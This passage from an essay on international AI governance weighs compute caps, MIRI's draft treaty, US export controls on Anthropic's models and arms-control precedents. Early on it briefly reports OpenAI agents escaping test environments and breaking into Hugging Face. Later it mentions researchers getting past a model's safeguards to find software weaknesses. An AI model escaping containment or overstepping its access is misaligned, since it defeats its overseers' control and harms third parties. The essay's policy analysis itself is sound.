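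The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In support of Narayanan and Kapoor, China's lag has stayed within its old range despite the American advantage in chips, and nobody has pulled far ahead. Frontier scores have risen steadily since late 2024, with no sign of explosive growth. But the gap between open and closed models in 2026 (8 points, or four months) implies that the frontier has been rising by about 24 points a year, well above the earlier rate of 14. That estimate is indirect and covers a short period, so it could easily mislead.

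Parrack also reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all called for a slower pace in 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They worried that AIs helping to build their successors could speed up progress until people lost control of it. The break-ins are stronger evidence of how hard AI is to control than of whether one country can get far ahead of another.

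Some warning of a decisive lead would probably appear in these numbers. If progress in AI research began to speed up further progress, the yearly rise in the best scores should keep increasing, and the followers' lag should grow past 14 months, its longest since 2023. In late 2026 the followers are six to nine months behind, which is weak grounds for expecting a single winner soon. But in the example of monthly doubling, a seven-month lead was enough.

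## Would the enforcing states control AI for everyone else?

Even if a cap kept every country from gaining a decisive lead, some governments would have to enforce it, and critics have warned since 2023 that those governments would hold too much power. In a debate that year on pausing AI, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that most treaties of this kind fail and that a successful one would involve some degree of global tyranny. *Pause For Thought* (2023), by Scott Alexander, summarizes the debate. Belrose counted permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe. On that view, a cap is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI more than it raises the risk of tyranny. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. If a cap halved that, a 10% chance of permanent tyranny would cancel the benefit for anyone who thinks the two outcomes equally bad.

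Matthew Barnett, another participant, worried about how long a pause would last. He pointed to temporary moratoria that became permanent, and to regulation so strict that nuclear power plant construction almost stopped for decades. He thought an indefinite pause would either collapse, with developers rushing to use all the better chips that had accumulated in the meantime, or governments would have to sustain it with increasingly draconian international pressure. MIRI's draft is open to this objection, because it has no test for ending the halt and either the United States or China could veto a decision to lift it.

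### What control over chips would let a government do

Supporters of a cap often compare AI chips to uranium, but monitoring chips could give inspectors more control over ordinary users. Uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch the enrichment plants and ignore everyone who uses the electricity. Hospitals, banks and universities use AI chips for thousands of purposes, so an inspector looking for a forbidden training run has to examine the computing itself, or rely on a device that does. Whoever can stop that run can usually stop lawful uses too.

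An enforcer could grant a state chips or permission to train a model, withhold them, or punish a state that went ahead anyway. Requiring two governments to agree limits their power to grant permission more than their power to refuse it. Suppose a Brazilian laboratory wants to use 10²³ FLOP to train a model for Brazilian hospitals. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, so neither government could permit it alone, but either could block it. If each independently had a 10% chance of refusing for reasons unrelated to safety, the laboratory's chance of being refused would be 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The United States and China could restrain each other under this rule, but Brazil would have to stay on good terms with both.

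How much a refusal hurts depends on two things. Let *s* be the share of a country's output that depends on foreign AI, and *r* the fraction of that AI which it could replace from another supplier:

Loss from being cut off = *s*(1 − *r*)

A country that relies on foreign AI for 5% of its output and could replace four-fifths of that would lose 1% of its output if it were cut off. If the share later rose to 60% and the country could replace only half, it would lose 30%, so the threat of a cutoff could grow thirtyfold without any change to the treaty.

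This matters most for Plan A, under which AIs would do nearly all the work by the late 2030s. MIRI's fixed ceiling would keep countries from coming to rely on ever stronger AI, so its enforcers would probably gain less control over other economies. A possible defense of Plan A is that it would make suppliers easy to replace. If 10 to 15 companies in several countries had equally good AI, a country cut off by one could turn to another, unless those companies' governments agreed to refuse it together.

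### Replies to the tyranny argument

David Manheim, who had proposed a monitoring agency like America's drug regulator, answered Belrose that most treaties do some good without achieving everything, and that none has yet led to global tyranny. Alexander called it "silly" to worry about world dictatorships. He thought global treaties go wrong because countries don't sign them or because the treaties don't work, as with the Kyoto agreement on climate change. He expected the public to abandon a ban as soon as it interfered with their laptops or required them to cede sovereignty to the United Nations.

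These replies work for a treaty that depends on the goodwill of almost 200 governments. They work less well for MIRI's draft, because the two strongest states would run it and could enforce it against a country whose voters hated it. American voters could press their own government to leave, but Portuguese voters would have no comparable way to end the arrangement. Manheim's appeal to past treaties is also weaker than it sounds, since those treaties did not put two governments in charge of a resource that nearly every industry may come to need.

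Alexander writes that California has come close to banning new houses, which people a century ago would have thought impossible without "a hypercompetent police state". Ordinary regulators did it. So Barnett may be right that a pause could drag on for decades even if Belrose is wrong about what enforcing it would take. But the comparison works better within a country than between countries. A builder in San Francisco has to obey the city, whereas a government that wanted superintelligence could ignore a foreign regulator until somebody threatened it.

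Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think few governments would need to be threatened into joining a treaty. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that leaders who understood the danger would want to join and help enforce the treaty because they would fear for their own lives. They concede that a leader who saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone might take the gamble. They expect an alliance of major powers would deter such a leader, but if deterrence failed, they would accept military force, even war.

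If this reply is right, the amount of coercion depends on how many leaders share MIRI's view of the risk. If nearly all did, the treaty would be a mutual promise among frightened governments, and the enforcers would have few people to coerce. If only Washington and Beijing did, they would impose their estimate of the risk on everyone else by force. A government that put the risk at 5% would then see enforcement as domination, whether or not the enforcers were right.

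### What other states would give up and gain

Most states could not build frontier AI today even if nobody stopped them. The United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). The European Union has less than 5%, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known major AI cluster in operation. A ban on frontier training would take little from these countries in the short run.

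A low cap would take more away from other countries. A training run at MIRI's proposed limit costs about a million dollars, which Mistral, the French company that is the European Union's most credible AI developer, could easily afford. Mistral would have to stop there while American companies kept selling models trained with hundreds of times as much compute. By signing, France would give up its chance to catch up and would remain dependent on American models.

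The two plans that put Washington and Beijing at the center would treat other states as follows:

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Say over the limits | Advice and a review conference every three years, but no veto | A voice in the public argument, with the outcome left to bargaining |
| Access to chips | Purchases from other members, within any world limit the two founders set | Purchases by licensed customers only |
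| Exposure to force | Any member may attack a suspected superintelligence project | Loss of AI services if the two powers destroy each other's chips |
| Protection from a rival's superintelligence | As long as the halt holds | Until about 2040, when the scenario allows superintelligence |
| Share of the benefits | Existing models remain in use; nobody has settled who would own a later global project | Published research and a choice of competing companies |

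Other states would join mainly for protection. If an American company built a superintelligence next year, Portugal would have no vote on how the company used it. A state with no chance of building one first gives up little by agreeing that nobody may build one, provided the enforcers also obey the limit. But under MIRI's draft, other members would have no right to see the raw inspection reports, so they would have to trust the two governments' claims that they were obeying it. Plan A is better on this point because any government could read the research that companies had to publish.

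Countries that make chips or chipmaking machines have more leverage than most. The Netherlands could withhold ASML's machines, without which nobody can make the most advanced chips, though it has already lost some of that freedom. American export controls of October 2022 drew Japan and the Netherlands unwillingly into the contest with China, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025). MIRI's draft would require both American and Chinese consent for sales of chipmaking machines. The Dutch would therefore give up more than most states by joining, but they would also have a better chance of bargaining for a vote, because the regime could not work without them.

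Poorer states have asked for the means to develop AI themselves. At a special summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants proposed shared regional pools of chips to give countries a basic level of computing power. A monitored data center could serve as such a pool, since MIRI's draft puts small owners' chips into shared facilities. Barbadian researchers could run existing models there, but they would need two foreign governments' signatures for any training run above 10²² FLOP, which is hard to reconcile with building AI on their own terms.

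### Plan A's missing procedure

Plan A depends on governments agreeing what to forbid, and it expects them to ban whatever training practices most nations consider unsafe, with each nation's opinion "weighted by bargaining clout". *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objected in July 2026 that this is not a procedure. States sign agreements partly to narrow what they have to bargain over. The World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes, for instance, is meant to produce outcomes different from those the stronger side could impose. Plan A's public research would give governments better information, but they would still bargain by threatening each other.

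The critic doubts that the gap would be easy to fill, because a rule that suited the United States would tend not to suit China. If the two powers had 45 votes each, all other states had 10 between them, and a decision needed 51, any two of the three groups could win. The other states, voting together, would then have as much influence as either power, which Washington and Beijing would probably both reject. If votes were instead proportional to compute, the United States, with almost three-quarters of the world's advanced clusters in Carnegie's figures, would win every vote alone. China would refuse such a rule, since neither it nor any other state would have any influence over decisions.

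The omission affects smaller states most, because they rely on procedures to be heard, while others have to listen to a powerful government anyway. The critic also asks whether the writers are predicting or merely hoping that their consortium of governments would decide wisely, since in the scenario it pauses AI at the right moment even though no rule would lead it to do so.

Kokotajlo, replying for the AI Futures Project, defended the loose structure as better than the present. He also said that he and his co-authors had worked hard to reduce the concentration of power, and that the current plans of Anthropic and OpenAI were at least as bad in this respect as the centralizing proposals people associate with AI safety. The comparison is fair if the alternative is a race that one company wins, but it leaves open what Brazil could do if the United States and China agreed on something that harmed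 it.

Another participant in the same discussion thought no such plan could avoid the problem, because the governments carrying out any plan to spread power would prefer an otherwise identical plan that let them keep the power for themselves. A defender replied that there are degrees of concentration, and that a group of governments, some of them democracies, is far better than one global dictator.

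The first argument assumes that the governments could agree on how to cheat everyone else. Rivalry between the United States and China would often prevent that, since each would suspect the other of taking the larger share. But both would gain if no third country became an AI power, and their quarrels would not stop them from keeping chips scarce elsewhere. Outsiders therefore have more to fear from cooperation between the two governments than from their disputes over training methods.

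### What Washington can already do alone

The United States can restrict other countries' AI without any treaty. Since October 2022 it has applied its chip controls to foreign companies as well as American ones. In June 2026 it also cut off the use of finished models.

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners defending computer systems. On June 12, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic announced the same day that it would disable both versions for everyone, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The order took effect immediately and covered even foreigners living in the United States, and the company had no reliable way to check users'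 nationality, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same weaknesses. On June 26 the government exempted some "trusted partners" from the restrictions on Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Customers regained access the next day. The shutdown lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

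The legal basis was new because the Commerce Department treated remote use of a model as an export, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three published opinions, and Congress was still considering a bill that would give it this authority. The license requirement also covered every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, which the firm calls "without precedent". An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the requirement.

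According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department often sends private letters telling exporters they need a license, but had never sent one this broad. The government did not publish the order, so other companies and foreign governments had to guess at the reasons for it. Some observers suspected a grudge, because the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February.

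For about two weeks, American officials decided which organizations in the world could use a leading AI model. According to Mayer Brown, another developer, at the government's request, released its next models first to a small group of partners it had disclosed to the government. Critics quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) called the controls a licensing system by another name. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that "It is never a good idea to have one option." Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that others can unplug infrastructure they control, according to Nolan. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the European Union to pool compute with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore.

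Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues in *The Anthropic episode* (2026) that the order may have been a legitimate or a disproportionate response to a security problem, but was not a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. The shutdown affected American users as much as European ones, which supports his reading of the motive. But a British hospital that lost its software had the same problem whatever the motive was.

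The shutdown was imprecise enough to hurt Americans, which limited how long Washington could comfortably keep it up. Monitored data centers, registered customers and chips with remote locks would let a government cut off one country without inconveniencing its own citizens, so it would have less reason to hesitate. A cap's enforcement tools could therefore make an existing power easier to use, even if the treaty's only purpose was to prevent superintelligence.

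A treaty could also constrain Washington. MIRI's draft would normally let members buy chips from one another, an assurance many countries lack today. A written rule with stated conditions is also easier to contest than an unpublished letter. Whether other states benefited would depend on whether the treaty replaced American controls or added to them. Under MIRI's draft, both powers, instead of one, would restrict chip exports to states that stayed outside.

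### A coalition of democracies instead

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want allies to host more of the chips. They propose a loose, American-led network of democracies that would build AI infrastructure together, share research on safety and adopt common standards for reporting incidents. It would have no formal governing structure or compute cap, and members would not need to agree on every aspect of AI policy.

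The idea builds on the leverage a government gains from hosting data centers. It can tax and inspect operators and require them to work with local partners. According to the Carnegie paper, a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI compute could do real harm by credibly threatening to take it offline, much as oil producers can by threatening to cut supply. In the paper's financial model of a 100-megawatt data center, a year's delay would cost an American project about $543 million of its roughly $10 billion lifetime value, while a doubling of electricity prices would cost it $441 million. This suggests that allied governments could attract more data centers, and so gain more influence, by approving sites quickly than by subsidizing power.

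This would spread control of chips among perhaps a few dozen governments, which neither MIRI's draft nor Plan A does. But the paper acknowledges that a Microsoft data center in Kenya is still largely foreign-operated, and that a model running there falls behind unless its owner keeps updating it. The paper came out in June 2026, the same month as the Anthropic order, which showed that an ally could do little when Washington cut off access to a model rather than a data center. The Carnegie paper calls allied worries about American reliability "understandable" but describes American technology and capital as indispensable.

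The coalition would also leave out China, which would keep racing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to stay ahead without needing a monopoly, and expect a clear lead to reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. A country that joined would have more influence than under MIRI's draft but less protection, because nobody would have promised not to build superintelligence. That may be the better deal for a government that fears Beijing more than it fears AI. States outside the coalition would gain neither influence nor protection.

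### How far governments had moved by late 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI incidents, but not about limits. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China's State Council calling it the "AI Dialogue". The American name is misleading, because Donald Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Both governments scheduled the next exchange for November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

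In Shenzhen that November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither side explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (Australian Institute of International Affairs, 2026) that a pause would fail because each country would have to give up an advantage without knowing whether its rival had. He considers a crisis hotline or a rule that a person must authorize lethal force possible between rivals, because a country benefits from keeping to either one whatever its rival does. He thinks middle powers such as Australia can draft such standards and bring rivals together, but cannot enforce a pause.

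MIRI's sequence also includes secure communication channels at an early stage, so the hotline could be a first step toward a cap. The two governments would still have to agree on chip registers, shared inspections and binding limits, and they have announced none of these. If they did continue, they would settle the terms between themselves, without other states.

The United Nations offers those states a seat but has no means of enforcement. In Barbados on November 23, Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to create a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to verify their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He said every country has a voice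 in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an existing UN forum. Common verification methods would be useful for a future cap, but Guterres did not propose a cap.

The American government has preferred agreements with companies. In September, Trump gathered leading executives, who signed a deal based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Amodei, Altman and Musk have called for a slower pace, but the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed.

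The Next Web reported that on November 9 six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. France and Canada could turn the Paris Call into a binding treaty among its signers, but without the United States and China, the treaty would leave out about nine-tenths of the world's AI compute.

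## Did earlier arms treaties spread power or freeze it?

The commentary on MIRI's draft treaty cites a precedent for almost every article, mostly from arms control. In the 2025 talk, Scher argued that these precedents show the proposal is not absurd, but warned that they don't make it easy. The precedents also show that treaties can affect power in different ways, since some arms treaties put strong and weak states under the same rule and others turned a temporary lead into a lasting right.

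### The plan to give the atom one owner

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. A State Department committee advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer concluded that inspections alone could not stop other countries from building them. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the committee's alternative, a United Nations body that would own all uranium mining and run every dangerous nuclear plant in the world. The body would spread the plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state would be far ahead if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil.

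Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the negotiations, presented a tougher version to the UN that June. In his speech, published by Atomic Archive as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed that only the proposed international agency could do research on atomic explosives, so that its legal authority would rest partly on "the great power inherent in possession of leadership in knowledge". The proposals for MAGIC and GUARD, the exempt laboratories in the 2023 papers and in *A Narrow Path*, rest on the same reasoning. An article from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls the committee's original scheme "an embryo of world government".

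The two sides disagreed about who should give something up first. Baruch wanted an early survey of the world's uranium, including Soviet deposits, but the United States would dispose of its bombs only once the controls were working. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets' only two bargaining chips were the secrecy of their research and of their uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue. Andrei Gromyko's Soviet counterproposal reversed the order by requiring every country to destroy its bombs within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws.

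They also argued about the veto. Baruch wanted to suspend it in the Security Council for nuclear violations, so that no great power could block its own punishment. Critics at the time thought this pointless, and Zaidi and Dafoe agree, because the only serious sanction against a great power that broke the agreement would be the threat of war, whatever the voting rules. The American and Chinese vetoes in MIRI's draft have the same limitation. They would matter for routine approvals and exemptions, but hardly at all if Washington or Beijing decided to race.

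Ten of the 12 members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's proposals in December 1946, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Stalin had started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials were just as reluctant, because they expected their monopoly to last for years.

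Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed secrets that Moscow thought it needed to survive. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain followed in 1952. The number of warheads worldwide rose from under 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Wallace's objection could come back in a negotiation over chips. Scher points out that American companies advertise their largest data centers. A shared register would therefore tell Beijing relatively little, but it would require China to reveal its smuggled chips. MIRI's staged approach partly addresses this, since each country would begin by tracking chips within its own borders.

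### Five nuclear powers and everyone else

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into two classes. The text, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Five qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The members' obligations are unequal:

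- The five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others to build them.
- All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear material.
- Every member may use nuclear energy peacefully and should help others to do so.
- Every member promises to negotiate in good faith toward nuclear disarmament, but without a deadline.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to admit inspectors, and each of them can veto any amendment. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so their privileges have no end date.

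Parts of MIRI's draft are more equal than the NPT, because its training limits and inspections would bind the United States and China too. In other ways it is harsher on small states. An NPT amendment binds only the countries that ratify it, whereas MIRI's council could change the rules for every member. A country can leave the NPT on three months' notice, but leaving MIRI's agreement would take twelve months' notice and require the country to surrender its chips. The draft would also let companies keep the models they trained before the agreement, which rewards those who got there first, much as the NPT's 1967 cut-off does.

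The proposal closest to the NPT is the Secure Chips Agreement, which Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, describes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). A country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of AI. A partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies could do the largest training runs. Other countries would get chips in return for complying, much as the NPT offers them help with reactors.

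The NPT has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). That count includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built bombs. South Africa secretly built a few, dismantled them and then joined in 1991. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Of the 186 parties that joined without the right to have them, only North Korea has since built one.

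President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Far fewer did, though the Non-Proliferation Treaty isn't the only reason, since many countries had no interest in a bomb and others relied on American or Soviet protection. Until 1991 the treaty's inspectors mostly checked sites that governments had declared, and they missed a secret weapons program that Iraq ran alongside its declared sites. Chip inspectors would face the same problem with unregistered clusters.

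The five nuclear powers recognized by the NPT have only partly kept their promise to disarm. The world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads in 1970 and about 70,000 in 1986, and it has about 12,000 now. Most of the decline came from the end of the Cold War and from separate agreements between Washington and Moscow. The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* argues that none of the five can credibly claim to be complying with the promise.

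At the May 2026 review conference, the five nuclear powers defended their shared privilege even though three of them were in open dispute over one another's arsenals. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft final document. According to the UN's record, one passage dropped during the negotiations said that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Members failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row, mainly because the United States and Iran could not agree on what it should say about Iran.

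Most members still have good reason to stay in the treaty, because it keeps their neighbors from arming. But they gave up nuclear weapons permanently in return for a disarmament promise with no deadline.

### Ratios at sea

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits that ranked its members' navies. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop a ruinous battleship race by capping each navy's total tonnage of large warships. Britain and the United States were allowed 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, which gave the first three a ratio of 5:5:3. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that the treaty listed by name the ships to be scrapped.

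Japan had asked for 70% of the American figure and got 60%. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that its diplomats would accept 60%. In exchange, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made Japan stronger near home than the ratio suggests.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped the battleship race for more than a decade. But it didn't limit total cruiser tonnage, so the navies competed in cruisers until another treaty limited those in 1930. A cap on training that left chips unlimited would probably shift competition in the same way, toward running more copies of each model.

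Many Japanese officers considered the ratio humiliating. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw from the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The next year Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the weight the treaty had allowed. Yet the ratio had arguably favored Japan. American industry was several times larger, and once both countries could build freely, the United States far outbuilt Japan.

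This is awkward for Plan A, whose growth permits would hold the American and Chinese economies at a negotiated ratio. The weaker country may find a fixed ratio intolerable even if it would be better off than in a race, because in a race it can still hope to catch up. Chinese leaders who expect to overtake the United States would see any ratio below one to one as keeping China in second place.

### A weapon banned for everyone

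The Chemical Weapons Convention is the nearest precedent for a cap with no privileged states. It entered into force in 1997, has 193 parties, and forbids all of them to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Members may keep small amounts of the most toxic chemicals for medicine, research and testing protective equipment.

Unlike the NPT's promise, this one had a schedule. Countries with stockpiles had ten years to destroy them under inspection. They ran very late, and the United States finished last, in July 2023. By then inspectors had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes that members had declared.

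The convention also makes inspections hard to block. If one member demands a surprise inspection of another, known as a challenge inspection, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member council vote against it, and neither country involved may vote. MIRI's staff borrowed this procedure but would let either founder block a visit, reversing the rule that protects weaker members. However, no member used the procedure in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because nobody wanted to start a diplomatic crisis.

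The convention's enforcement has been less equal than its rules. After a 2017 sarin attack that international investigators blamed on the Syrian air force, the United States fired missiles at the airbase the attack came from. Britain blamed Russia for using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018 and responded with sanctions and expulsions. The right to use force in MIRI's draft would probably be applied just as unequally, because attacking a small country is far safer than attacking a nuclear power.

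The strong states also gave up little by banning chemical weapons. By the 1990s American and Russian generals had nuclear weapons and little need for nerve gas, and Congress had already ordered most of the American stockpile destroyed. Scher argues that superintelligence would be similar, because a misaligned one would kill its builders along with everyone else, so nobody could use it to win. If leaders believed that, an equal ban on superintelligence should be as easy to accept as the chemical weapons ban. But leaders who expected to control a superintelligence would think they were giving up the most valuable weapon in history.

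An equal ban also needs inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had none, and the Soviet Union signed it while running a vast secret biological weapons program.

### How limits end

Washington and Moscow treated each other as equals in their own treaties. According to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991 after nine years of intermittent talks, let each country deploy at most 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. New START, in force from 2011, cut this to 1,550 deployed warheads under slightly different counting rules and let each country inspect the other up to 18 times a year.

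New START gave Russia and the United States the same privileges, and neither could cheat easily. But the arrangement depended on no third country having a comparable arsenal. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia offered to respect the old limits for another year, but the United States wanted new talks that included China. China refused, arguing that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its responsibilities onto others. For the first time since 1972, no agreement limits the size of the American and Russian arsenals.

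Talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026). In November, Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

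A two-country deal on AI could fail in the same way if a third country caught up. MIRI's proposed worldwide limits would reduce that danger, but a new AI power might wait indefinitely for a seat on the council. India, for example, might object to its lesser status in 2045, as Japan did in 1934.

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 ended differently, because the United States, its strongest party, withdrew. Iran had agreed with the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union to limit its uranium enrichment to 3.67%, shrink its stockpile and admit inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. Any of the major powers could restore the UN sanctions without facing a veto, which protected them against Iranian cheating, but Iran had no comparable protection against them.

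The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later and was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and that September the European parties brought back the UN sanctions. At the 2026 review conference, Iran complained that two countries with nuclear weapons had attacked the inspected facilities of a country without them.

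MIRI's exit rules would bind a departing United States too, but in practice only China could put much pressure on it to obey them.

### What equal treaties had in common

These treaties resemble different parts of the AI plans:

| Treaty | Who was limited | Who accepted inspection | Outcome | Closest AI proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Every state, under one international owner | Every state | Never adopted | MAGIC and GUARD |
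| NPT | Everyone except five states | States without the weapon | Nine armed states, no date for disarmament | Belfield's chip agreement; the special role of the two founders in MIRI's draft |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Five navies, in fixed ratios | Nobody | Lapsed in 1936 | Plan A's limits on growth |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Everyone | Everyone | Declared stockpiles destroyed; some use since | The 2023 draft treaty; MIRI's training limits |
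| START and New START | Two states, equally | Both | Expired in 2026 | Plan A's shared ceiling and exchange of auditors |
| Iran deal | One state | That state | Collapsed after the United States left | Chips in return for limits on one country |

The treaties that froze a hierarchy named the privileged states, or set a date or ratio that had the same effect. The NPT and the Iran deal also required only one side to accept inspections. The more equal treaties set the same limit for every state they covered and let each side inspect the other. Deadlines mattered too. The United States finished destroying its chemical weapons 11 years after the last extended deadline, but the NPT set no deadline for it to give up its nuclear weapons.

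Six cases can't establish much, and the balance of power may have shaped the treaties rather than the reverse. Washington and Moscow accepted equal limits when their arsenals were already roughly equal, and countries gave up chemical weapons when the strongest armies could do without them. If treaties mostly reflect the balance of power at signing, an AI treaty signed now would too. American and Chinese models are close in capability, but the United States has far more chips, so the two governments would probably agree more easily to an equal limit on training than to equal numbers of chips.

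### How far chips resemble bombs

Zaidi and Dafoe list several reasons to be careful with the nuclear comparison. Governments owned the early nuclear industry, whereas private companies build most AI. Everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima, while the danger from AI is still largely theoretical. The value of nuclear weapons also levels off once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, so a rival hiding a few hundred warheads was not an urgent threat. Nobody has found such a plateau for AI. If there is none, small violations would matter more than they did under START, and enforcing an equal limit would require stricter inspections.

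The everyday uses of chips are a smaller obstacle to a treaty than they seem. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows chlorine for purifying drinking water but bans its use as a weapon, as in the First World War, and provides for inspections of chemical plants. But chemical inspectors can test for traces of a banned compound, and a finished training run leaves no such traces on a chip.

The economic stakes are also far higher for AI. Scher compares it with CFCs, the ozone-damaging chemicals that governments agreed to phase out under the Montreal Protocol. The CFC market was about $10 billion when governments acted, while Nvidia was worth $4 trillion in 2025. Comparing a market's size with a company's market value overstates the gap, but the gap is clearly large.

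Chips are easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect. Belfield finds that each sensitive good on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. This small number of suppliers would help a cap work and also help create a hierarchy, since the few governments that host those companies could decide who gets chips.

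Finished AI models are much harder to contain than bombs. In August 1945 the American government published an official account of how it had built the atomic bomb, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. The Soviet Union still needed four years to test a bomb, because it had to find and process the uranium. Controls on nuclear material have worked as well as they have because a country that knows how to build a bomb also needs the material. Controls on chips could similarly slow a country that wanted to train its own model, but a country that stole a finished one would need only enough chips to run it.

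## Would monitored data centers give governments more power over their citizens?

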